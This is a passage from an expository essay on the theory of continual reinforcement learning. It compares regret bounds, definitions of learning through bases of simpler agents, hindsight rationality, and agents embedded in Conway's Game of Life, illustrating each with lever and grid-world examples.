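where $S$ is the number of situations, $A$ the number of actions, and $\tau$ a measure of how long it takes to assess the best policy the agent can represent. The size of the environment doesn't appear. In the long run, regret per step shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes about 32 times as much experience.

If the distortion $\Delta$ is above zero, the agent's long-run loss is at most $4\Delta$ per step. This bound is close to the best possible, because in some environments every policy that acts on the situation alone loses at least $\Delta$ per step.

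In one example, a service station takes one customer at a time, and each customer pays a dollar. Fast service costs 50 cents per step and always finishes within the step. Slow service is free but has a one-half chance of finishing by the end of each further step. Arrivals depend on the slowest service among the last dozen customers, but the agent keeps track only of whether a customer is present. Two simpler agents start with slow service and never switch, because they see no gain from a small change. The Q-learning agent found that faster service brings in more customers, and it earned more than the other two on average over 200 simulations.

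The complexity of the world still matters, but now through $\Delta$. When the world is far larger than the agent, the agent will often sort histories with very different futures into the same situation, and the theorem then permits a large permanent loss. Dong and colleagues also name the fixed sorting rule as a limitation, since some programs, such as DeepMind's MuZero, learn their own. The agent's visit counts also grow without limit, so a strict cap on entropy would rule it out in its current form.

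### Which information is worth acquiring

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) studies how an agent that can't store everything chooses what to learn. It divides the agent state into a summary of the current situation, knowledge about the environment, and other data that the algorithm needs, such as random numbers. The knowledge can't hold more information about the environment than its own entropy, so a limit on memory also limits how much the agent can know.

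Identifying a complex environment completely can take infinitely many bits, and an agent that seeks all of them may spend its life learning irrelevant details. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which complex but meaningless patterns on a television screen attracted a curious agent. They propose that the designer choose a learning target $\chi$ that is simpler than the environment but would still let the agent act well. Suppose an agent faces one of 1,024 equally likely games. Identifying the game takes 10 bits. If one strategy works well in half of the games and another in the rest, learning which to use takes only one bit.

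Their regret bound shows what the designer trades off:

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\mathbb{I}(\chi;\mathcal{E}) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Gamma_t} + \text{Regret}(T\,|\,\pi_\chi)$$

$\mathbb{I}(\chi;\mathcal{E})$ is the information the target contains about the environment $\mathcal{E}$, and $\pi_\chi$ is the policy the agent would follow if it knew the target. The information ratio $\Gamma_t$ is the square of the expected reward the agent gives up at step $t$ compared with $\pi_\chi$, divided by the information it gains about the target. If the ratio stays the same, replacing a ten-bit target with a one-bit target makes the first term about a third as large. The second term grows if the simpler target leads to worse actions.

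The bound assumes that the agent's remaining uncertainty about the target never increases. An agent that must drop old knowledge to make room for new can violate this assumption. The theory therefore fits agents that work toward a fixed target better than agents that keep relearning.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

Judging an agent against its computing resources is an older idea. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian objected to the ideal of perfect rationality, under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given its information. Computation takes time, so no real agent can do this in a nontrivial environment. Letting the agent take as long as it needs doesn't solve the problem, because a chess program built that way would find the right move but might take $10^{50}$ times too long. An agent could also work out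 how best to think about each decision, but that takes time too and may be harder than the decision itself.

Russell and Subramanian instead ask which program the designer should install. A machine $M$ can run a finite set of programs $\mathcal{L}_M$. If $V(l, M, E)$ is the value that the machine achieves in environment $E$ when it runs program $l$, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

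Because the set of programs is finite, a best program always exists. Such programs have been constructed for a simple class of machines and tasks with time limits, such as automated mail sorting.

The Stanford objective has the same form as bounded optimality, with $\psi$ and $\pi$ as the program and average reward as the value. But in Russell and Subramanian's model, the environment keeps changing while the program computes, and the agent may do nothing in the meantime. In the Stanford model, each step's computation must finish within that step. Bounded optimality also depends on a particular machine, whereas Kumar and colleagues reduce the machine to a number of nats. Their theorems therefore hold for any design, but don't account for which programs a given machine can run.

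Russell and Subramanian also cite a result by Abraham Neyman that complicates the Stanford assumption that more capacity always raises reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by defecting. If players with unlimited memory know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to defect. If each player's number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. The best available agent can't get worse as capacity grows in an environment that doesn't react to that capacity, but the assumption can fail when other agents adapt to how much each can remember.

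### Whose probabilities these are

In both theories, the designer chooses the program, and the work of finding it doesn't count against the agent's budget. In the Stanford theory, $\mathbb{P}$ also expresses how likely the designer considers each observation. Kumar and colleagues note that in real applications, usually nobody can write down the function $\rho$ that gives these probabilities. Lu and colleagues likewise treat the environment itself as random because the designer is uncertain which environment the agent will face.

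An agent's entropy and error therefore depend on what its designer knows. If the designer doesn't know which coin is in play, the agent that remembers one coin toss has a state entropy of 1 bit and an informational error of 0.21 bits. If the designer knows it is the heads-heavy coin, the state has an entropy of 0.47 bits and contains no useful information, because the last toss no longer helps to predict the next. The informational error is then zero, although the agent hasn't changed.

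Informational error measures how much worse an agent's predictions are than its designer's best predictions. If the designer's beliefs are wrong, an agent with zero informational error will be wrong in the same way.

This choice applies to any agent, including a thermostat or the Half-Moon tracker, and doesn't require deciding what the agent believes. But it describes a small agent from the viewpoint of someone who can keep the entire history and reason from it perfectly. Human designers can do that only in simple models like the coin examples, and the agent can't do it because $P^*_t$ depends on history that it has already discarded.

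## Defining learning that never ends

Kumar and colleagues score agents by long-run reward, so continual learning is worthwhile only where it increases that reward. They do not give a test for identifying the problems where it always does. Abel and colleagues propose one, calling a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. Stopping is hard to define because their framework treats an agent as a function from histories to action probabilities, and that function stays the same however much the agent's behaviour changes.

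### Agents built from simpler agents

Their solution is to describe learning as switching among simpler agents. A basis, written $\Lambda_B$, is any set of agents that the designer chooses as building blocks. For a neural network, each setting of the weights could be one base agent. A learning rule $\sigma$ picks a base agent for each history, and the resulting agent $\lambda$ acts as that base agent would:

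$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

Here $\sigma(h)$ is the base agent in use after history $h$, and the second $(h)$ applies it to that history. When gradient descent adjusts a network's weights after a new observation, it moves from one base agent to another.

A basis *generates* a set of agents $\Lambda$ if every agent in $\Lambda$ amounts to some pattern of switching among base agents, on all the histories that can occur. An agent *reaches* the basis if it can stop switching. That means there is a possible history $h$ and a single base agent $\lambda_B$ such that

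$$\lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh') \quad \text{for every possible continuation } h'$$

After $h$, the agent's behavior is indistinguishable from the base agent's. A continual learning agent is one that the basis generates but that never reaches it.

A continual reinforcement learning problem then has four parts: an environment $e$, a performance measure $v$, a set $\Lambda$ of available agents, and a basis inside $\Lambda$ that generates $\Lambda$. The problem is continual if none of the best agents in $\Lambda$ ever reaches the basis. If even one of them would reach it after some possible history, however unlikely, the problem isn't continual.

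### Two levers and a clock

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers at each step. For the first ten steps, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. The rewards then swap every ten steps, forever. Performance is the average reward. The basis has two members, "always left" and "always right". A learning rule can pick either one at any step, so the basis generates every agent that chooses its lever without randomness. Let $\Lambda$ be the set of all these agents.

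Each base agent earns 0.5 per step. An agent that switches levers every ten steps, in time with the payments, earns 1 per step. Any agent that settles on one lever earns 0.5 from then on, so the best agents never settle, which makes the problem continual.

If the ten-step alternator is added to the basis, it is still one of the best agents, but it is now also a base agent, so it has reached the basis from the start. The problem is therefore no longer continual, even though the levers give the same rewards as before.

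Abel and colleagues prove that almost any continual problem stops being continual if the designer adds all the best agents to the basis. The exception is a problem in which every available agent is already either a base agent or a best one, because adding the best agents would make the basis equal to $\Lambda$, and it has to stay smaller. They also prove that no base agent in a continual problem is a best agent.

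The choice of basis can also make a problem with a permanent answer count as continual. Suppose the left lever always gives a reward and the right one never does. Take as the basis one agent that pulls left on even steps and right on odd steps, and another that does the opposite. At every step one of them pulls left and the other pulls right, so together they generate the same set $\Lambda$. Relative to this basis, an agent that always pulls left switches between the two at every step and therefore never stops learning. Settling on either one would halve its reward, so no best agent settles, and the problem is continual.

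Requiring the smallest possible basis does not rule out such oddities, because both pairs have two members and generate the same agents. Abel and colleagues use these pairs to prove that a smallest basis need not be unique.

They also prove that every agent counts as a learner relative to infinitely many bases that do not contain it. One such basis can be built by numbering the possible histories and defining two base agents. The first copies the original agent on even-numbered histories and does something different on the rest, and the second does the reverse. Switching between them reproduces the original. The same construction works with three or more base agents. The agent therefore behaves "as if" it were searching, a phrase they borrow from economics, but this implies nothing about its inner workings.

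### Ten tasks that switch at random

Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with ten grid worlds that have the same squares and moves but different walls and rewards. At each step, the current task switches to another with probability 0.001, so a task lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent sees which square it is on but not which task is active.

The basis contains the policies that choose an action at random 15 percent of the time and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. Each task has its own best policy, so a policy that suits one task fails after the task changes. Abel and colleagues conclude that every best agent keeps switching among these policies.

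The paper compares two versions of Q-learning over 250 runs, one with a constant step size of 0.1 and one whose step size gradually falls to zero. The constant-step learner earned more reward on average, which the paper calls unsurprising. The experiment illustrates a problem the paper had already argued was continual, so it could not have counted against the definition.

Whether the learner with the shrinking step size counts as a continual learner depends on the exact wording of the definition. If its step size is $1/n$ after $n$ updates, the steps shrink toward zero but their sum is infinite, so a long enough stay in any one task would still bring the learner to that task's best policy. Such long stays are improbable but always possible, so strictly the learner never reaches the basis and counts as a continual learner, even though it hardly changes after a few million steps. If its step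 size instead falls to exactly zero after a finite time, it does reach the basis. Abel and colleagues mention looser versions of their relations, in which an agent need only come close to a base agent or settle with high probability, but their main theorems use the exact version.

The definition also covers supervised learning. Suppose an agent labels a stream of objects and scores +1 for each correct label and −1 for each wrong one, while the mix of objects and labels shifts. If the basis is the set of all fixed classifiers, the problem is continual when every best agent keeps switching between classifiers. If one classifier remains best, the problem isn't continual, even though the data keep changing.

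### Is the basis arbitrary?

The definition may seem empty if a change of basis can make a continual problem non-continual, or the reverse. Abel and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies.

They conjecture that any definition built on ideas like learning and convergence will depend on an arbitrarily chosen reference object. This is plausible, since we can only say that an agent changed by comparing it with something, but they offer no proof.

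They also argue that in practice, memory and computing power limit the designer's choice of basis. The designer picks a network architecture that fits those limits, and the possible settings of its weights become the basis. Gradient descent then searches among those settings. On this view, a problem is continual if no single setting of the weights stays good enough forever. This is close to what the Alberta and Stanford groups mean by a small agent in a big world.

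This reply is strongest when the device is specified before the basis. If a device can store only which lever to pull, "always left" and "always right" are the natural basis, and the swapping levers are a continual problem. If it had a counter that goes up to 20, it could store the alternator, and the problem would have a permanent solution.

The definition is less clear-cut when there are two reasonable ways to divide up the same system. For example, a language model's weights can stay fixed while its answers adapt to the conversation. If the base agents are weight settings, the model has already settled on one, but if they are fixed ways of replying to the latest message, it may never settle. Abel and colleagues leave the connection with in-context learning to future work.

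### Does a clock learn?

The ten-step alternator meets the definition of a continual learner relative to the two fixed levers, even though it ignores its rewards. If the levers started to swap every 13 steps instead of every ten, it would keep alternating every ten steps and earn 0.5 on average.

An agent that changes levers whenever a pull goes unrewarded misses one reward at each swap, so it averages 0.9 in the ten-step world and about 0.92 in the 13-step world. Most people would say that this agent responds to experience and the clock doesn't. Of the two, though, only the clock is among the best agents in the ten-step world, because the reactive agent has to miss a reward to detect each swap, while the clock has the timing built in.

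The Stanford measure of capacity distinguishes a clock from a reactive agent because a clock's state has zero entropy. If the designer doesn't know how often the levers swap, the reactive agent's state holds information about the past. A definition could therefore exclude clocks by requiring that an agent's switches depend on what it observes.

That repair would still leave a harder case, in which the levers swap at random, with a probability of 0.1 before each pull. No policy based only on a clock can average better than 0.5, while the reactive agent averages 0.9, the best possible. But "change levers after a pull that earns no reward" is also a fixed rule, and if a designer put it in the basis, the problem would stop being continual. As with the Half-Moon tracker, the question is whether the rule amounts to learning or only to a short memory, and under the definition the designer decides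 this by choosing the basis.

### No general test for settling

Even with an agreed basis, no algorithm can decide in all cases whether an agent will reach it. Abel and colleagues prove this using the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program ever finishes. No algorithm can answer that question for every program.

In their construction, the environment runs a program one step at a time and shows the agent each stage. The agent reports "not yet" until the program finishes and "halted" from then on. The basis contains one agent, which always reports "halted". The first agent reaches the basis exactly when the program finishes, so a procedure that could always decide whether an agent reaches a basis would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar argument shows that no procedure can always decide whether a basis generates a set of agents.

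The construction needs an environment that can hold a computation of unlimited size. If the environment, the agent and a finite list of base agents all have finitely many states, one can in principle check every combination of their states, though a real network would have far too many to check. Watching the agent can't replace this check, because an agent that has behaved like one base agent for a million steps may still switch to another on the next step.

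### When a finite agent has converged

Every agent that runs on a computer has a finite number of internal states. A companion paper, *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023), examines what convergence means for such agents. Its bounded agent has finitely many states, a starting state, and fixed rules for acting and for updating the state. As in the Stanford model, a change in a network's weights is a change of state.

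Under one of their definitions, an agent has converged in behaviour when $c_t$ can fall no further, where $c_t$ is the smallest number of states a machine would need to reproduce everything the agent might do from time $t$ onward. For an agent that has finished exploring a row of slot machines and will always play the same one, $c_t$ is 1. For an agent that has settled on a fixed policy in a Markov decision process, $c_t$ is at most the number of possible observations.

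$c_t$ is a whole number that never rises and never drops below 1, so it must stop falling after a finite time. Every bounded agent therefore converges in this sense, including those that keep updating their weights forever. Agents differ in the level at which $c_t$ settles.

The lever clock needs 20 states, ten for each lever, at every moment. Because that number never changes, the clock has converged before its first pull under the companion paper's definition. Under the definition paper, it is also a continual learner relative to two base agents, one that always pulls the left lever and one that always pulls the right, because it never stops switching between them. "Convergence" in the companion paper is therefore not the opposite of "continual learning" in the definition paper, although the same six researchers wrote both.

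The other definition in Abel and colleagues' companion paper concerns performance, and it adapts the idea of distortion from Dong and colleagues. Here distortion is the largest gap in the agent's expected future performance between two moments when it is in the same internal state:

$$\delta_t = \sup\ \big|\,v(\lambda, e\,|\,h) - v(\lambda, e\,|\,hh')\,\big|$$

The supremum covers all pairs of histories after time $t$ in which the agent returns to the same state. Performance has converged when $\delta_t$ stops falling. If $\delta_t$ ends at zero, the agent's state always determines its future performance.

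The clock's distortion is zero in the ten-step world. In the 13-step world, the same clock position sometimes coincides with a lever that gives reward and sometimes doesn't, so the distortion stays above zero if performance means discounted reward. If performance means long-run average reward, the distortion is zero there too, because the clock's expected average is 0.5 from any point.

An agent can have zero distortion without having learned anything. In a Markov decision process, any bounded agent that always remembers its latest observation has zero distortion from the first step. Whenever it returns to the same weights and the same observation, its future looks the same, even if its weights are still poor and about to improve. A Q-learning agent without enough memory to tell the observations apart can have distortion above zero forever.

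Abel and colleagues also found that textbook convergence is hard to reproduce in a finite machine. The classical proof that Q-learning converges requires step sizes that keep shrinking toward zero, and a machine with finitely many states can't represent infinitely many step sizes. Whether some finite version of Q-learning can converge in the classical sense is an open question.

### The Alberta alternative

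Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a new definition isn't enough, because the standard theory has continual learning's opposite built into it. They name four foundations that they would replace:

| | Traditional foundation | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | Markov decision process, usually with the assumption that the agent can return to earlier states | History process, in which observations may depend on the entire past |
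| Goal | A fixed product, such as an optimal policy | Good behaviour in response to experience |
| Measure of success | Expected sum of rewards | Hindsight rationality |
| Test environments | Episodes that restart | Environments with no restarts and no clear state |

The traditional foundations support one another. A researcher who wants an optimal policy needs a model in which one exists, and restarting episodes make it easy to train a policy and then score it. Bowling and Elelimy count the Go program AlphaGo, the control of balloons in the stratosphere and Bowling's poker program DeepStack among the successes of this approach. But if an environment requires continual learning, learning cannot end with a fixed policy. Bowling and Elelimy credit an earlier version of this point to the 2024 paper "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning".

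Their history process is essentially the environment that Abel and colleagues use. The main difference is how they measure success. Estimating an expected sum of rewards requires either restarting the world or assuming that early choices can always be undone. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the argument, says that long-run average reward, which the Stanford group uses, has a similar weakness. If some choices are irreversible, a high average may show only that the agent was lucky enough to end up where rewards are high.

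Suppose two travellers must each enter one of two valleys, knowing nothing about either, and can never leave. Ann ends up in the poor valley and finds the best routine there, which earns 2 a day. Ben ends up in the rich valley, where the best routine earns 10 a day, but he keeps to one that earns 6. Average reward ranks Ben above Ann, even though she has adapted to her valley as well as anyone could and he has not done so in his.

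### Regret about the situations that arose

Hindsight rationality captures this difference. The idea comes from the theory of games, where *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020) measured a player's regret for not having changed its strategy in some systematic way. Bowling and Elelimy call such a change a deviation and write it as $\phi$. "Whatever you were going to do, pull the right lever instead" is a deviation. The agent's regret for ignoring it over $T$ steps is

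$$\rho(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G_t\,|\,h_t,\ \phi \text{ applied from } t \text{ on}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G_t\,|\,h_t,\ \text{no change}\big]\Big)$$

Here $G_t$ is the discounted reward over a fixed number of steps after $t$. Each term compares two futures that start from the actual history $h_t$. An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if its regret for each deviation shrinks to zero over time.

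Once Ann is in her valley, she has no regret, because she could not have earned more by changing her routine on any day. Ben's regret never shrinks, because he could always have earned 4 more a day by changing his.

The choice of valley also counts, but only in the first term of the sum, whose share of the average falls to zero as $T$ grows. An agent can therefore make any single mistake, however harmful and easy to avoid, and still be hindsight rational. This makes hindsight rationality a suitable measure of how well an agent adapts, but a poor guide for designing an agent that is about to make one irreversible decision.

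Bowling and Elelimy answer three objections, one of which is that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned. They reply that an agent that acts with enough randomness can estimate this by giving extra weight to the times it happened to act as the deviation prescribes. The estimate is right on average, but it can be very noisy. Suppose an agent pulls the right lever 10 percent of the time and wants to evaluate ten straight pulls to the right. It will produce such a run on average once in ten billion tries, and the estimate has to multiply that run's reward by ten billion. The method therefore needs short horizons or a lot of random behaviour, which reduces reward.

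Another objection is that an agent that had followed the deviation all along would have faced different situations. They agree, but deliberately use regret to measure only how much the agent would prefer to have changed its behaviour in the situations it actually met.

The last problem, which they concede, is that the measure doesn't rank agents. Ann and Ben faced different situations, so comparing their regrets doesn't show who did better overall. Researchers may still need expected reward for leaderboards.

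Whether an agent passes the test also depends on which deviations are allowed. Suppose the only deviations are to pull left forever or to pull right forever. In the ten-step world, an agent that always pulls left has no regret in the long run, since pulling right would have earned just as much. It passes the test while earning half as much as the clock. If the deviations include the reactive rule, which earns 0.9, the same agent has a large regret. Bowling and Elelimy point out that the policies their agent can choose from play the role of Abel and colleagues' basis. So the Alberta proposal also depends on a reference set, which gives some support to the conjecture that every such definition does.

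They claim that without assumptions about the environment, vanishing regret against all fixed policies requires continual learning. This can be true even though the frozen agent achieves vanishing regret in the ten-step world, because an agent has to achieve it in every environment. An agent that always pulls left fails in any environment where the right lever always gives the reward.

Elelimy and colleagues ran experiments in which current algorithms failed to keep learning, and they report that regret of this kind could measure the failures. They suggest testing agents in modest environments, with the agents restricted enough that the environments are big relative to them. In *Forager* (2026), which Elelimy co-wrote, Tang, Xiong and colleagues introduce a lightweight testbed in which the agent sees only part of its world. They object that most earlier experiments used one-off designs and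 concentrated on networks that lose the ability to learn.

### A changing world or an unsettled agent

The survey by Khetarpal and colleagues starts instead from a changing environment. Their general continual problem is a decision problem in which any part may depend on time: the available states and actions, the rewards, the transition probabilities, the possible observations and the function that produces them. They classify problems by scope (which parts change) and driver (what causes the change). A passive driver, such as the seasons, causes change regardless of what the agent does. An active driver depends on the agent's actions, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. A hybrid driver combines both.

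If everything could change arbitrarily, past experience would not help predict the future, and learning would be impossible. Researchers therefore usually assume some limit, such as a maximum rate of change or long periods without change. Khetarpal and colleagues also include problems with a stationary driver as special cases, so their definition is more useful for classifying problems in the field than for determining whether a problem requires learning forever.

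Three lever problems show how much the two approaches can differ. The last column adds the ten-step clock to the basis of fixed levers.

| Payments | Does the environment change over time? | Continual, basis of two fixed levers | Continual, basis of two every-step alternators | Continual, fixed levers plus ten-step clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left always pays 1, right pays 0 | No | No | Yes | No |
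| The paying lever swaps every ten steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Left pays between 1 and 2 depending on the season, right pays 0 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

With the natural basis of fixed levers, a changing environment doesn't always require continual learning. In the seasonal problem the rewards never stop changing, but an agent can stop learning once it has found the left lever. The rules of the Half-Moon World never change, but an agent with one adjustable number does better if it keeps adjusting that number. Kumar and colleagues likewise conclude that limits on information can make perpetual adaptation worthwhile in a stationary environment.

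Whether the environment changes also depends partly on how it is described, as it did for the coins that keep being swapped. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that any decision process with changing transitions or rewards has constant rules once the time is added to the hidden state. For the swapping levers, adding the position in the 20-step cycle is enough. Their classification depends on what the state includes, much as Abel and colleagues' definition depends on the choice of basis.

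Researchers now also use the DeepMind definition in arguments about products. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a deployed agent faces a continual problem, and should keep learning, if it can't be optimal but still receives a reward signal. They allow exceptions, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game. They also distinguish continual problems from the difficulties of particular methods, so a problem isn't continual just because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones.

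One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers. It learns from users' reactions, with a new round of deployment and data collection every one and a half to two hours. Behdin and colleagues report that it made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. These figures don't separate the effect of frequent updates from the effect of learning from users at all.

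The definition also doesn't determine how often an agent should update. If a company retrains its model once a year forever, the company and its model together keep moving from one setting of the weights to another, so they are a continual learner relative to a basis of fixed weights, just as Cursor's system is. Behdin and colleagues object to retraining only when performance has dropped. To show that this is worse than updating every few hours, they need evidence about reward, since an agent that does either never stops learning.

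## An agent simulated inside its environment

In the theories described so far, someone has to impose the limit on the agent. Kumar and colleagues set an upper bound on the entropy of its state, and in the DeepMind definition a designer chooses which agents are available. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They describe the environment as a computation and the agent as a small part of it, so the agent is limited because it has to fit inside the environment. Lewandowski had earlier written with Kumar and Van Roy about simulating big worlds.

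### The case against explicit constraints

Researchers have limited how much data a learner may store, how complex a function its network can compute, and how much arithmetic or energy it may use. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits can be ad hoc. There is no reason in the problem itself to let a learner keep 1,000 examples rather than 10,000, and the choice may determine which method performs best. They add that the Stanford limit on information is hard to measure or enforce outside simple examples. Kumar and colleagues concede part of this, since networks usually retain far less information than their weights could hold.

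Their last objection is that explicit constraints reduce the benefit of larger agents, which has driven much of the progress in machine learning. The Half-Moon World, for example, has only twenty squares. An agent that knew its rules and could store twenty probabilities would keep an exact belief about its position and would not need a crude running estimate. A researcher therefore has to limit the agent for the world to remain big relative to it. This objection is weaker if the researcher raises the limit in stages and measures the reward at each stage. The advantage of an embedded agent is that its limit is justified at every size.

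In most of reinforcement learning, the environment is finite and an agent could in principle become larger than it. In Marcus Hutter's theory of universal artificial intelligence, the environment can be any computable process, and the ideal agent, AIXI, is too powerful for any computer to run. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring put a version of AIXI inside its environment, but they did not study learning under limited capacity. Lewandowski and colleagues combine an unlimited environment with an agent of any finite size.

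### Where does the agent end?

A theorist who puts an agent inside its environment must decide which part of the environment is the agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field has neglected such questions because of a habit they call the environment spotlight. Researchers have a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent, only particular agents such as Q-learning.

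The other two dogmas are that learning means finding a solution and then stopping, and that maximising reward can express every goal. Abel and colleagues would abandon the environment spotlight and the idea that learning ends, but keep reward with reservations. A reward function of the usual kind can represent a goal only if the underlying preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that any two outcomes be comparable, which is doubtful for values such as happiness and justice. Lewandowski and colleagues present their work as a departure from these dogmas. Their model includes the agent, and its objective doesn't need an external reward.

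Jiang (2019) showed in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that where we draw the boundary can change what a theorem guarantees. Programs that learn Atari games usually shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The program behaves the same either way, but the states are different, so the best achievable future reward for each state and action generally differs too.

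His smallest example has two situations, A and B, which occur equally often. The agent has one action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. Its only hypothesis is that the action earns 0.5 everywhere. If the agent's observations distinguish A from B, the hypothesis is wrong in both, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A standard theorem guarantees only a reward of at least $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$, although no reward is below zero. If the boundary is drawn so that the observations don't distinguish them, there is one situation with a random reward that averages 0.5. The hypothesis is then exactly right and the theorem guarantees 0.5, although the agent earns the same reward in both descriptions.

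The assumption that changes from false to true here is realizability, which in Jiang's setting means that the agent can represent the true values. Javed's stronger version of the big world hypothesis is that the agent cannot represent the optimal value function. Whether that is true of a given agent can depend on where we draw its boundary, so a claim that an agent is too small should specify the boundary. Comparing rewards is safer because, as Jiang notes, the reward a fixed policy earns in expectation from the start of a run doesn't depend on the boundary.

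According to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What Is an Agent?* notes that when a person uses a stick, we might count the stick as part of the person or leave it out. The example goes back to Niels Bohr. Abel and colleagues conclude that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, just as a problem can have many plausible bases in the DeepMind definition of continual learning. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift over time, as the agent comes to control and understand more of its surroundings.

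### A grid that can run any program

Lewandowski and colleagues need an environment that can run any agent and in which each agent takes up limited space. They call this a universal-local environment, and their example is John Conway's Game of Life. Life is played on an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. This rule and the starting pattern determine everything that happens.

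Life is universal because patterns on the grid can act as a universal Turing machine, the standard model of a computer that can run any program. Some pattern could therefore run a thermostat, a Go program, or a neural network together with its learning algorithm. Life is local because each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its neighbours, and the same rule applies everywhere. Lewandowski and colleagues use Life to show that such environments exist, and don't propose programming an agent in it.

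Because the rule is local, we can study a patch of the grid as a system with inputs. To compute the next state of a 100 by 100 patch, we need the patch and the ring of 404 cells around it. Influences can travel one cell per step, so to predict the patch 100 steps ahead, we need a surrounding band 100 cells wide, which contains 80,000 cells.

An embedded agent has input cells $X$, output cells $Y$ and internal cells $\Theta$. Given an input $x$ and an internal state $\theta$, it produces an output and a new internal state:

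$$y = \pi(x;\theta), \qquad \theta' = u(x;\theta)$$

If the agent is a neural network, its internal cells hold the weights, $\pi$ is the policy and $u$ is the learning rule. These equations resemble the Stanford ones, but here the grid computes them, and one agent update may take many grid steps.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent whose update takes $k$ grid steps faces a partially observable Markov decision process if its input cells are exactly the cells that can affect its internal cells during those steps. The hidden state is the whole grid, the observation is the contents of the input cells, and the agent is a policy with memory. If other cells could also affect the agent's memory, its observation and current state would no longer determine its next state.

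To meet this condition, an agent with 100 by 100 internal cells that takes 100 grid steps per update would have to observe all 80,000 cells around it. A protective wall wouldn't reduce the number, because the definition must hold for every pattern on the grid, including those in which the wall is broken. Real machines observe much less of what could affect them. Damage to the agent can occur in this model, but it counts mathematically as an observation that scrambles the agent's memory.

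### A limit that comes from size

If the agent's internal state takes up $n$ cells with two possible values each, it has at most $2^n$ configurations. It can therefore carry at most $n$ bits from one update to the next, and its entropy is at most $n$ bits. This is a Stanford-style cap, except that the agent's size sets it instead of the theorist. A larger agent has a higher cap, but the grid outside it is still infinite.

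For example, the ten-step lever clock needed 20 states, so it takes at least five cells, which have 32 configurations, because four have only 16. Lewandowski and colleagues also mention that an embedded agent can't be arbitrarily small, and that simulating one of its updates may take several steps of the environment. The agent therefore can't generally see or respond to the world in as much detail, or as quickly, as the world changes.

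They also argue that an agent can't produce a sequence whose period is longer than its number of internal states. This is true if its inputs never change, but an agent that can write on its surroundings can exceed that limit. A Turing machine is a finite control unit that reads and writes on an unlimited tape, and an agent in Life has an unlimited grid around it. A clock with too few internal cells could keep part of its count outside and read it back. A similar problem arose in the Stanford theory with an agent that writes its observations to a disk.

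Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, discuss an example of external memory from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga and Otto are each on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. If the notebook is part of Otto, his capacity is larger than if it isn't.

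Harutyunyan and colleagues go further and question whether agent and environment can be cleanly separated. They criticise the usual model of partial observation because it assumes that the world has a complete state, which the agent just doesn't fully observe. Life has such a state, the grid, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove that under their condition the agent faces exactly this kind of partial observation problem. Their agent is inside its environment, but the boundary between the two is as sharp as in the standard theory.

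### Complex behaviour that the past predicts

A limited agent in an unlimited world may still have no reason to keep learning, as the example of the thermostat showed. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore give the agent an objective, called interactivity, under which they expect continual learning to help. Interactivity is high when behaviour is complex but predictable from the agent's past.

They measure complexity by program length. The algorithmic complexity $\mathbb{K}(x|y)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sequence $x$ when given $y$. The agent's behaviour at time $t$ is its input and output together, $b_t = (x_t, y_t)$. Its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

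$$\mathbb{I}_T = \mathbb{K}(\text{next } T \text{ steps}) - \mathbb{K}(\text{next } T \text{ steps}\,|\,\text{past behaviour})$$

The Stanford measures depend on a designer's probabilities, while algorithmic complexity applies to a single sequence and doesn't require probabilities. It depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for all sequences.

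Ignoring such constants, we can estimate interactivity for three simple kinds of behaviour, each with a future 1,000 bits long. A program that prints 1,000 zeros needs about 10 bits to specify the number 1,000. A random sequence almost never has a program much shorter than itself, because there aren't enough short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of this length has a program shorter than 990 bits.

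| Next 1,000 bits | Complexity | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros, like the past | About 10 | About 10 | About 0 |
| Random and unrelated to the past | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 0 |
| Random, but an exact repeat of the last 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 10 | About 990 |

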